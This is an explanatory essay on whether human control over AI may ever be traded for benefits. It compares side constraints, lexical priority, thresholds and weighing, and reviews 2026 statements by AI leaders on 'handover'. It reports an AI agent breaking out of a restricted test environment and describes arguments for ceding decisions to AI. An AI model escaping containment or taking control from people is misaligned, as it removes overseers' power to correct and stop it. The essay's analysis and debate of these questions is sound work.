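# Should human control over AI ever be traded for other benefits? Side constraints, lexical priority and their critics

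## What it means to cede control, and four ways to value keeping it

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) is people's power to decide what AI systems do, to correct or stop them, and so to keep directing their own societies. Leaving more decisions to capable AI systems could bring large gains in health and wealth, but it could also leave people unable to take those decisions back. Some people hold that humanity must never cede control of its future to AI, whatever the benefits. Others hold that control is one good among many and can be traded for enough of the others. AI companies began to argue about this openly in late 2026, with statements such as OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, but the main positions come from a much older debate in moral philosophy about whether some things should never be traded.

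This duty falls on people and institutions. It concerns what a minister may sign, what a company may build and what a legislature may permit. Which rules developers should build into an AI system is a separate question. Even if a developer trained a system to obey every order to shut down, a government would still have to decide whether to put that system in charge of its budget. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) compares this decision to a nonprofit board's choice of chief executive. The board may reject a candidate who is honest and follows every order, because the candidate's values would take the organisation somewhere the board does not want to go. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, also puts the responsibility on people, arguing that organisations give control away "one delegation at a time" when nobody inside them is in a position to refuse.

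### Delegating a task, ceding control, risking its loss

Delegation means letting AI carry out a task while people set the aims and can take the task back. A driver who lets a navigation app pick the route has delegated. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, uses that example to explain a principle under which people choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI, which then works towards objectives they chose. Conn then asks whether the driver would also let the car choose the destination, a much less comfortable prospect.

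Taking a task back depends on human oversight, people's ability to understand, correct, override and stop an AI system. McKee's demanding standard for control requires a particular person who can notice when things are going badly wrong, object, shut the system down and undo what it did, and who stands to lose something by failing to act. A committee with the formal power to overrule an AI would not meet this standard if its members lose nothing by staying quiet.

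Ceding control means giving AI authority over a society's direction in a way that people cannot later take back. A government that let an AI draw up its entire budget, but could end the arrangement at any time, would have delegated a great deal without ceding control. Real arrangements will often be harder to classify. The LessWrong post *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems, once in charge, might hand decision-making back to people, and therefore advises against dismantling human institutions in the meantime. But if people can regain control only when the AI chooses to return it, they have ceded it, even if the AI later returns it.

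When people deliberately cede control to an AI they believe to be benevolent, this is usually called handover, and its supporters are sometimes called handoverists. Williams (2026), a critic, defines the belief in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* as the view that humanity should hand control to some all-powerful AI, which would then have the final say over the future of the species. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) supports a similar idea in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, which argues for giving AI most high-stakes decisions once the systems are coherent, well tested and aligned (roughly, having aims that fit what people intend). Whether such a plan would cede control depends on whether people could still take it back.

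Risking a loss of control is different again. People who delegate mean to keep the power to take the task back, but they may be wrong about having it, because the system might resist or nobody may remember how to do the work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same distinction in an interview summarised in EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), where he said that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. Ceding is passing control on by design, while people who only delegate risk losing it by accident.

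Specialists don't agree on what "loss of control" means. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared existing definitions and found that some cover any loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others apply only when there is no clear path to regaining control. It proposes three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The narrow sense, in which people cannot regain control, is the relevant one for a comparison with ceding control.

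Kokotajlo draws a different distinction, using two terms that come up often. People hand off trust when they put AI systems in a position to do them serious harm if the systems chose to. They hand off decisions when the AI decides in practice, even if a person still formally approves. In his programming examples, someone who uses AI-written code without being able to spot a planted security hole has handed off trust, and someone who presses a key to accept nearly every design suggestion has handed off decisions. At the largest scale, a handoff of trust means that AI systems could plausibly take over the world if they tried, so it creates a risk of losing control. A large handoff of decisions counts as delegation as long as people set the aims and can reverse it, and as ceding control once they cannot.

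### Two kinds of ethics and four positions

Consequentialists judge a choice by the state of the world it brings about. In the standard version, the right choice is the one that brings about the most good. Deontologists hold that some choices are wrong however much good would follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the example of a surgeon who has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. If nothing else of importance follows, a consequentialist has to approve of killing the one to save the five, while a deontologist can hold that the killing is wrong.

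Many consequentialists value things other than happiness and lives, and human control could be one of them, even a very important one. So both consequentialists and deontologists can care strongly about human control. They differ over whether to treat it as a good to maximise or as a limit on what anyone may do. Side constraints and thresholds are deontological, while lexical priority and weighing are ways of ranking outcomes, and a consequentialist could adopt either.

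A side constraint is a limit on what an agent may do, rather than a goal for the agent to promote. The idea is closely associated with the philosopher Robert Nozick, who wrote about it in 1974. Applied to AI, it means that no government or company may cede control, even for good results. The limit applies to each agent's own conduct. Rawling, in *Deontology*, explains this with killing: on the strict view, you may not intentionally kill an innocent person even if that is the only way to stop others from killing many more. Likewise, a government could not cede control to stop two other governments from ceding theirs. Philosophers call someone who allows no exceptions an absolutist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces that attitude to Kant, who endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish".

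Under lexical priority, one value ranks so far above another that no amount of the lower makes up for any loss of the higher. The name comes from dictionaries, where words are sorted by their first letter, and the second letter matters only when the first letters tie. Someone who ranks human control above lives and wealth in this way will consider lives and wealth only when choosing between options that keep control equally safe. In most cases, that person will act the same way as someone who treats control as a side constraint. They disagree when both options put control at risk. If ceding control in one country were the only way to preserve it in two others just like it, the ranking would favour ceding, but the side constraint would still rule it out.

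Threshold deontology is the view that an agent may break a constraint only once the stakes pass some level. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, one may not torture an innocent person to save two others, but may do so to save a thousand, provided the threshold lies between two and a thousand. Some threshold deontologists fix one level for every constraint. Others use a sliding scale, on which a graver wrong needs higher stakes to justify it, so ceding control of one small country might take less to justify than ceding control of all humanity's future. These thresholds concern the size of the stakes, whereas a risk threshold is the probability of violation below which an act does not count as breaking a constraint. A person can accept either kind of threshold without the other.

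On the weighing view, control is one good among others, and people can trade it for enough of them, though "enough" may be an enormous amount. Kokotajlo gives a weighing answer to the question of when people should hand off trust or decisions: "When the benefits outweigh the costs, of course." Anyone who answers this way has to put the goods on a common scale. They also usually rely on aggregation, which means adding benefits or harms to different people into one total. And they have to count the benefits forgone through caution, meaning the lives, health and wealth lost by not using AI or using it later.

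### The alliance example

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, an alliance of governments could let an AI system run its health research and public spending. The system would save 100,000 more lives a year than the alliance would alone, or 2 million over 20 years. The governments would set the system's aims and intend to keep the power to take the work back, but there would be a 1 in 10,000 chance that people could never regain control.

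In a second version, the system would save the same 2 million lives, but the governments would knowingly give it permanent authority over the direction of their societies and sign away any means of taking that authority back. This agreement cedes control, whereas the first only delegates it, at some risk.

| Position | Version 1: a 1 in 10,000 chance of no way back | Version 2: permanent by design |
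|---|---|---|
| Side constraint | No verdict until its holder decides whether running this risk breaks the constraint | Refuse |
| Lexical priority | Refuse, if the ranking covers small chances and refusing is the safer option for control | Refuse, unless refusing puts control in at least as much danger |
| Threshold | No verdict until its holder decides whether the risk breaks the constraint and, if so, where the threshold lies | Refuse if the threshold is above 2 million lives; otherwise weigh |
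| Weighing | Sign if permanent loss of control is less bad than 20 billion deaths | Sign if permanent loss of control is less bad than 2 million deaths |

A believer in the side constraint would reject version 2, because the governments would be ceding control on purpose, and the 2 million lives do not change that. In version 1 they do not intend to give anything up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one common form of deontology applies its strict bans to what a person intends, whether as an end or as a means, and allows good consequences to justify merely risking a bad result. A believer who holds that form has no absolute objection to version 1. But the rule "never cede control" leaves open whether risks count, so another believer might say it also forbids exposing a society to any chance of permanent loss, or to any chance above a threshold of 1 in 100,000, and would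 refuse.

Lexical priority can be illustrated with pairs of numbers, where the first is the chance that people keep control and the second is the number of lives saved. Refusing the first agreement gives (1, 0), and signing gives (0.9999, 2 million). Lexical priority considers the second numbers only when the first are equal, so the alliance refuses. It would also refuse if signing carried only a one in a billion chance of losing control. This assumes that the ranking applies to probabilities as well as to certain outcomes, which a person who accepts lexical priority might not have settled. It also assumes that refusing carries no risk of losing control. If refusing left the alliance with a 2 in 10,000 chance of losing control by some other route, it would give (0.9998, 0), and the same ranking would favour signing.

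A threshold deontologist has to specify the threshold to judge version 2. If it is 100 million lives, it would be wrong for the governments to sign. If it is 1 million, the constraint no longer binds, but the governments would still have to weigh the loss of control against the lives at stake before signing could be right. Threshold deontologists disagree about how to reason once the threshold is passed. Some might weigh consequences in the ordinary way, while others might give extra weight to the fact that the governments themselves would be doing the wrong. For version 1, a threshold deontologist must also decide whether a 1 in 10,000 chance counts as a breach. If it does not, ordinary weighing applies from the start.

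The weighing view requires a figure, *L*, for how bad a permanent loss of control would be, measured in deaths. If every life counts equally and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a loss counts for one ten-thousandth of that loss, the expected loss from signing the first agreement is *L* ÷ 10,000. Signing saves 2 million lives, so on this view it is better to sign whenever *L* is below 20 billion. That is more than twice the number of people now alive, although a permanent loss would also affect people not yet born. In version 2 the loss is certain, so signing is better only when *L* is below 2 million. Someone whose figure lies between 2 million and 20 billion would sign the first agreement and refuse the second.

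## Public commitments never to trade human control away

Campaigners and AI executives have said publicly that human control should not be traded away, but few have said which of the four positions they hold. Their wording gives some clues. Some forbid an act outright, some would allow it under a stated condition, and some rank control above other goods.

### A ban, and a condition for lifting one

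The bluntest wording is in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Under the heading "Human Control Is Non-Negotiable", the declaration states that humanity must remain in control and that people should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI. Calling control non-negotiable makes it a side constraint, since it may not be traded for any benefit. On its own, though, the part about delegation would let people choose to delegate everything permanently. Another principle mostly prevents this by stating that AI development must not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". That would rule out version 2 of the alliance agreement, in which the governments sign away any means of taking authority back.

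Version 1, which carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an irreversible outcome, is harder to judge by the declaration. The declaration calls for independent review, before development, of highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious", but it doesn't specify what probability of such an outcome a reviewer should accept. It doesn't rank its 33 principles either, apart from calling this one "non-negotiable", and signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the list. It is fairly specific about enforcement. Overseers could prohibit a system, and executives responsible for systems that cause catastrophic harm would face criminal penalties.

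The drafters want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly all mental work, until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, from the same institute, contains very little beyond this ban and its two conditions. Its signatories take no position on ceding control to a weaker system, and they don't name anyone to enforce the ban.

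### Altman's remarks in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 Sam Altman told the United Nations Security Council that increasingly autonomous systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". He argued for keeping powerful AI under human control and international oversight (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*), and asked countries to adopt shared standards for the most advanced systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). That month he also backed independent auditors and safety evaluations, but said that pacing AI development does not mean stopping it (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). Someone who holds the weighing view could say all of this, because Altman did not say what he would give up to avoid the danger.

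Altman's post of early November went further. The Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* paraphrased it as a demand that human oversight constrain progress towards superintelligence. "Always" rules out people stepping aside at a later date, and if control constrains progress, progress has to give way when the two conflict. Webindia123's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026) called human control a "fundamental condition" for AI development, though that phrase is the reporter's. If it is a fair summary, developers would have to keep meeting the condition for as long as they build AI, unlike the condition in the Superintelligence Statement.

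### The dispute over handover

By then people had begun to argue about whether the AI industry wanted humans to stay in control at all. On 22 October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, gave a lecture at Harvard about what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he meant the belief that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society and will increasingly run its companies and governing bodies. Ball said people agree on this because they find it inevitable, not because they think it is good.

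Ball told the audience that he despised this consensus. He also had to dispute its forecast that AI would inevitably take charge, because if that were true, nobody could keep a promise never to cede control. He argued that its adherents had overestimated how fast AI displaces people. If they had been given a description of today's systems five or ten years ago, he said, they would probably have predicted far more joblessness than there is now. He conceded that he might be wrong, and that many basic tenets of liberalism might have to be abandoned if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay version that OpenAI published on 18 November, notes that the views are not necessarily the company's.

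Meanwhile, the dispute had reached a wider audience. On 11 November, *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) described a conversation with an unnamed employee of a big AI lab who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. The employee did not prefer this outcome but thought it much better than everyone dying, which is a weighing argument. Five days later, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley posted about "handoverism", which brought the term to many more people, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Others publicly rejected the idea, including the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who disavowed the silent consensus (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Being Against Handoverism*).

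On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that many people at Anthropic think superintelligent AI ought to be given "some decision-making power" that humanity now holds. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions told Mills that a consensus had developed among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems instead of fighting to keep it. Mills did not say how many employees held this view. It is also unclear how much power they would hand over. "Some decision-making power" might be power that people can take back, but giving up the fight to keep control sounds like ceding it.

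The remarks that Mills attributed to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, are on the record and mostly narrower:

- In February 2026 he said that people would really want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI.
- The same month he argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first.
- In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to people.
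- In a 2024 essay he sketched one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people.

The economic proposal comes closest to letting AI govern, though Amodei suggested that the AI's criteria could derive from human values. He did not say in any of these remarks that the arrangement should be permanent. Mills also reported him saying that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even where AI makes better decisions.

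Other evidence in the article is harder to weigh. An old Anthropic slide, which came out in litigation, described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubts that it had full corporate approval. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that Amodei has often advocated human control, and that the company trains Claude, its AI system, not to undermine human oversight. Such training restricts what Claude does but doesn't settle how much authority Anthropic or a government may give Claude.

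Executives at rival companies publicly opposed handing control to AI. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Altman had already called giving AI control a "terrible idea" in a *New York Times* interview on 18 November, EconoTimes reported. Ball told Mills that the silent consensus was extraordinarily common in AI safety circles and that some people there do think it good.

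Amodei replied the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) notes that Amodei opposed letting AI govern but had more mixed views on automating particular tasks, and thought that automating some of them would save many lives. Axios stood by its reporting.

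By saying "never", Amodei rules out trading legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Those two benefits don't obviously include the 2 million lives in the alliance example, but his reasoning probably covers them. He compared rule by AI to autocracy and argued, in Castro's account, that faster decisions by a central authority would not justify giving up self-determination. Someone who would refuse a dictator who ran hospitals well should presumably also refuse the AI in version 2. Amodei's sentence fits both a side constraint and lexical priority, because he did not discuss sacrificing self-determination in one place to save it in others.

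But Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* reports that he also called AI-led governance a "terrible idea", the phrase Altman had used. That is much weaker than "never", since an idea can be terrible because of its likely results, and better results might then make it acceptable.

### OpenAI's pledge of 30 November

Five days after Amodei's post, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it at the cost of humanity's control over its own future, and that every leading lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

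Altman and Brockman rank a future with human control and no superintelligence above one with superintelligence and no human control. They expect a great deal from smarter AI, including treatments for diseases, so they are turning down a very large benefit. The ranking still falls short of lexical priority, because a person on the weighing view would make the same choice if the loss of control seemed bad enough. Lexical priority would mean that no benefit could justify losing control, not even preventing some other catastrophe. Altman and Brockman also call this ranking of outcomes a commitment, which turns it into a ban on an act, namely building superintelligence in a way that surrenders control.

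How much this ban forbids depends on how it treats risk. Any attempt to build superintelligence carries some chance that people lose control. If every such chance counts as surrender, the pledge rules out superintelligence altogether, which the company can't intend, since it plans for superintelligence with limits. If only a certain or deliberate loss counts, a lab could run large risks without breaking its word. Altman and Brockman give no probability. They ask labs to show "sufficient safeguards" before passing each capability threshold, under limits that can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. This part of the statement sets conditions that developers can meet, but, as Constantin points out, it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

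The pledge also covers only superintelligence, so governments could sign version 2 without contradicting it if the alliance's AI were a weaker system. Altman and Brockman do take a clear position on handover, however. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*), so good intentions in the AI would not be enough for them.

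OpenAI's November statement opens with the belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and "ensure" that people remain in control. The word "maximize" implies that empowerment comes in degrees, while "ensure" suggests that control is a requirement. In an earlier document, *Our principles*, OpenAI wrote that it could imagine future periods in which it would have to "trade off some" empowerment. The two texts are compatible if empowerment and control are different things. For example, restricting access to a dangerous model leaves users with less power, but people as a whole may keep just as much control. OpenAI would have to explain how to distinguish the two, because many small losses of empowerment could leave people unable to take control back.

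None of these statements gives a figure for the chance of losing control that its supporters would accept.

| Statement | Main form | Treatment of small risks | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | Condition: no superintelligence until two requirements are met | Scientific consensus on safety and control | None |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, January 2026 | Ban on ceding control, with a condition for superintelligence | Independent review where control is in doubt | Overseers with power to prohibit; criminal penalties |
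| Altman at the UN, September 2026 | Recommendation | None in press reports | International oversight |
| Altman's post, early November 2026 | Standing condition on progress | None in press reports | None in press reports |
| Amodei's post, 25 November 2026 | Ban on trading self-determination for efficiency or security | None in press reports | "Legitimate democratic processes" |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November 2026 | Ranking, with conditions for each step | "Sufficient safeguards" | None |

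### Whether the companies act on their words

The day after the OpenAI statement appeared, Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is too strong if labs would have to stop at a threshold until they had adequate safeguards. But nobody has set the threshold yet, and it can move, so it doesn't stop any lab today.

Amodei had made a similar complaint about his rivals. In his post he accused them of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without changing their products, and argued that every company keeps releasing models that automate more work. The charge applies to Anthropic too. In June the company disclosed that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥让AI接管人类意志说法荒谬，并讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026). That is extensive delegation,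 but it cedes control only if people could not take the work back. Amodei responds in the same report that it would be unsafe to let Claude build the next frontier model without substantial human oversight and understanding.

In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) objects to Amodei's appeal to democracy. Lovely argues that a legitimate democratic process would start by deciding whether to build such a technology at all, and that nobody has voted on this. Anthropic once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles it trains Claude on, but they had no say in whether Claude should exist. In September Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how AI "is used", which also leaves out the decision to build it. When a CBS interviewer asked Amodei that month whether he would hand the technology over to the government, he spoke of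 oversight by a combination of democracies, which would take years. Lovely points out that Amodei thinks powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. If that forecast is right, the oversight Amodei favours would come too late for the most important decisions.

Critics disagree about whether Amodei's disavowal of handover is sincere. Williams doesn't believe it, and considers support for handover a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He calls the framing of the Axios report uncharitable, since people already leave some decisions to AI whenever they use it to write code. The remarks that Mills quoted fit Mowshowitz's reading better. They show Amodei willing to delegate a great deal, including the use of lethal force, but they don't show him willing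 to make that delegation irreversible.

Mowshowitz argues that AI companies across the industry know handover is unpopular but have no better plan for what happens once superintelligence exists. He considers the alternatives he has seen either worse or too unstable to last, except for not building superintelligence in the first place, which he thinks is no more doomed than handover. Altman and Brockman say they would accept that outcome if they had to, but they have not said when they would decide it was necessary. Mowshowitz also quotes a pseudonymous OpenAI employee known as roon, who wrote that handover is easy to oppose in principle, but that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI because that is what has brought success.

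Both companies can point to things they have given up. OpenAI says that in September it paused training and testing of its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a restricted test environment, and that this came "at a real competitive cost". It wants shared rules so that careful labs don't fall behind. On the day of OpenAI's pledge, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei also published detailed proposals for legislation that day, which partly answers Lovely.

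These steps are evidence that the companies will give up something for safety, but only weak evidence that they would never trade control away, because a company that held the weighing view would also accept a six-week delay to reduce a serious risk. The harder case would be a lab that had a superintelligence ready to train, expected enormous benefits from it and could not show that people would stay in control. Altman and Brockman have said what they would do in that case, but no company has reported facing it.

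## The case for treating human control as a side constraint

Someone who holds the weighing view can refuse version 2 of the alliance agreement, in which the governments give an AI permanent authority, on the grounds that losing control would outweigh the benefits. Someone who believes in a side constraint has to defend the harder claim that the governments may not sign even if the AI would rule better than they do and everybody knows it. The best-known defence of limits like this is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a libertarian book about how little a state may do to its citizens.

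### Rights as limits on action

Suppose a sheriff could stop a deadly riot by punishing an innocent person. Someone who treats rights as goals will compare the rights violated on each side and may tell the sheriff to go ahead. According to teaching notes from Pomona College, Nozick instead treats the innocent person's right as a constraint on what the sheriff may do, so it isn't weighed against other people's rights. Nozick held that the constraint applies even when breaking it would prevent more violations of the same kind.

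Nozick's argument starts from the difference between trade-offs within one life and trade-offs between people. A person who accepts a painful operation to avoid a worse illness suffers the pain and gets the benefit. Utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, extend this reasoning to society and accept a loss to one person for a larger gain to others. Nozick replied that society is not a being that suffers and then benefits. "There are only individual people," he wrote, and a policy that sacrifices one of them uses that person for someone else's benefit.

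According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, this gives Nozick too easy a target, because a utilitarian needn't believe in a social being and can simply hold that it is rational to reduce losses, whoever bears them. Even if gains to some people can't justify a loss to another, Nozick must still show that whoever imposes the loss has wronged that person. The entry describes what he offers in support of this step as suggestive but not compelling.

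Nozick also left open, in a footnote, whether people may break a constraint to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror", and said he hoped largely to avoid the question. Sanchez (2006), in *When Is a Side Constraint Not a Side Constraint?*, uses torture to show why the question is awkward. If you may torture one person to save a million, what about 900,000, or 100? Wherever you draw the line, it begins to look as if refusing to torture was always worth exactly that many lives, and the constraint was only a heavy weight on an ordinary scale. Sanchez suggests that people sometimes choose which scale to use instead of weighing everything on one, though he doubts there is any systematic procedure for choosing.

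Anyone who would cede control to prevent human extinction, but not to save 2 million lives, needs an answer of this sort. An absolutist doesn't need one, but has to refuse to cede control even when refusing means that everyone dies and no one is left to exercise that control.

### Whom good AI rule would wrong

Nozick argues against sacrificing some people for others, but it isn't obvious that version 2 sacrifices anyone, because the citizens who lose control are largely the same people who get the better hospitals. Nozick himself conceded that an argument against sacrificing one person for another doesn't rule out paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good.

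The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the problem with a legal distinction between liability rules and property rules. A liability rule lets others take what is yours without asking if they compensate you in full, while a property rule requires your agreement, whatever they offer to pay. If a liability rule protects self-government, an AI may take control without people's agreement as long as it delivers enough health and wealth to compensate them. A side constraint on ceding control therefore needs a property rule. Nozick was inconsistent about which rule protects rights. In his chapter on risk and compensation, he allowed some violations if the victims are compensated, but also wrote that such a system uses people as means. In a later chapter, on property, he returned to the property rule.

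Even the weaker rule forbids taking something without consent when full compensation is impossible. It may well be impossible when control is taken permanently, because citizens who later judged the compensation too small would have no way to demand more.

A possible reason to give self-government the stronger protection comes from Nozick, who valued people's ability to guide their lives by an overall plan they accept. He thought a person needs this ability to give life meaning. But it concerns a person's own life, and an AI could run the budget and the army while leaving everyone free to choose a job, a spouse and a religion. No ordinary citizen steers society today either, since one vote in an electorate of 100 million almost never changes the result.

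So the right is better understood as a right to an equal share in decisions that bind everyone, or as a right that belongs to a whole people. International law recognises something like the second, since the two main human rights covenants of 1966 both begin by stating that all peoples have the right of self-determination. The widespread objection to colonial rule is probably the best support for the idea. Few people now think that a colonial government could have justified its rule by building enough hospitals. But colonial governments were seldom benevolent, so people may object more to what they did than to who was in charge.

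### Power that nobody can check

In political philosophy, republicans hold that you are unfree whenever someone else can interfere in your life at will, even if they never do. Philip Pettit revived this tradition in his 1997 book *Republicanism*. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never hurts him and lets him do as he likes. The slave still depends on that kindness lasting and can do nothing if it ends. Pettit calls this domination, and a kinder master would not remove it. The slave needs a check on the master's power that he can use himself. For citizens, such checks include courts, elections and ways to contest decisions.

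Version 2 fits the example closely. The AI might spend public money wisely for centuries, and citizens would still have no means of removing it. A supporter of handover could reply that a master's mood may change, whereas engineers could make an AI's good intentions permanent, so that it was unable to interfere at will. But citizens would have to trust that the engineers had succeeded. They could do nothing if the engineers had made a mistake, or if citizens' own ideas about good government changed.

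It is also unclear who would be dominating them. In Pettit's sense, domination is something only agents do to each other, so a drought can ruin a farmer without dominating him. An AI may not be the right kind of agent. If it isn't, the domination comes from the people who chose its aims and made that choice permanent, because they have imposed their will on everyone who comes after them.

Pettit, however, treats freedom from domination as a goal for the state to promote, and argues explicitly against treating it as a constraint. A government that followed him would choose whatever left the least domination overall. It might even prefer an AI that freed millions of people from abusive employers and secret police, if it thought the AI's own unchecked power was the lesser evil. To get a side constraint from Pettit's idea, one has to add Nozick's, and hold that each person has a claim against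 anyone who would put them under unchecked power.

Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Zhou, who says he is not an expert, thinks that every person, group and AI is a coalition of wills competing for control. He argues that no settlement lets all of them win, so a permanent peace would permanently disempower some, who would be right to reject that. He concludes that nobody could trust any single force with authority over all these wills.

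If Zhou is right about this, no AI could rule well for everyone, so a consequentialist would also refuse version 2 and no constraint is needed. But his essay also raises an objection that he wants on the record whatever happens: "I do not consent." This objection doesn't depend on any forecast of how the AI would rule, though it does need a theory of whose refusal counts, because every government has subjects who object to it.

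Zhou also worries about a loss of control that could happen without any government agreeing to it. He hears the voice of Anthropic's Claude in conference slides, videos and articles that serious people send him, and writes that "we should never yield control of our minds." A duty not to cede political authority doesn't cover this, since these people chose to let Claude write for them.

### Who has the right to sign

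In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that competence doesn't give anyone a right to rule. An expert who claims power may well be correct, but that doesn't make the expert the boss. Joseph Raz held almost the opposite view, that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by deciding for themselves. A wise enough AI could pass that test. But Raz made an exception for matters where it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. He and a defender of human control could still disagree about whether the direction of a society is one of those matters.

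John Locke gave an older argument in the *Second Treatise of Government*, where he wrote that a legislature holds its power by delegation from the people and so cannot transfer it to anyone else. In version 2, the ministers who sign would therefore be giving away something they hold in trust, however good the AI is. This answers both of the awkward questions, because the right belongs to the people and the ministers violate it. A company that put an AI in charge of a country would be in a worse position than the ministers, because it never had the authority at all.

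Version 2 takes away every future electorate's power to decide what to do next on every subject that the agreement covers. This makes it different from the irreversible decisions that governments make all the time. When a government floods a valley for a dam or gives up territory in a peace treaty, later governments have to live with the results, but they can still decide what to do next.

Teslo makes the legitimacy complaint against current plans to hand control to AI. Her main example is a recent essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. As she reads him, he would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent.

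Much of her essay is about a different kind of loss, in which people become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct. She has found no satisfying account of how they would stay useful to one another. Only the complaint about consent and democracy supports a ban, because someone on the weighing view can count these other losses and still decide that the benefits outweigh them.

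Officials hold public authority on behalf of people who are entitled to check how they use it. An official who permanently removes that check by giving control to an AI wrongs each of those people, including those not yet born, as soon as the transfer is signed. Even if the AI then governs well, that doesn't undo the wrong, just as investing stolen money well doesn't undo the theft.

Even so, the wrong may not be so serious that nothing could justify it. Richard Arneson's *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticises Nozick for sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". The case against ceding control has the same weakness. One can accept that signing version 2 would wrong people and still think a government should sign it if the alternative were terrible enough.

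### Machines that decide to kill

Lawyers, diplomats and campaigners have argued about such a constraint for more than a decade in the debate over autonomous weapons. In a position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), defines these as weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, so the person who activated it can't know in advance who it will hit, or exactly when or where.

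In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013), who held that United Nations (UN) post, asked governments to suspend work on autonomous weapons while the world discussed them. He supposed for the sake of argument that the weapons could obey the laws of war and would save lives on average, then asked whether it was inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill. If so, he wrote, "no other consideration can justify" the weapons' use. Such a prohibition would have the same form as a Nozickian side constraint. It would also protect enemy soldiers, whom a human soldier may lawfully shoot.

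Heyns thought that a human must make the decision to kill and take responsibility for each life lost. Handing the decision to a machine removes the moment in which somebody might hold back. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," he said when he presented the report, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. He also cited the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the laws of war implicitly require a human to make the decision to use lethal force. If he is right, any death that results from a machine's decision is arbitrary, and human rights law forbids arbitrary killing.

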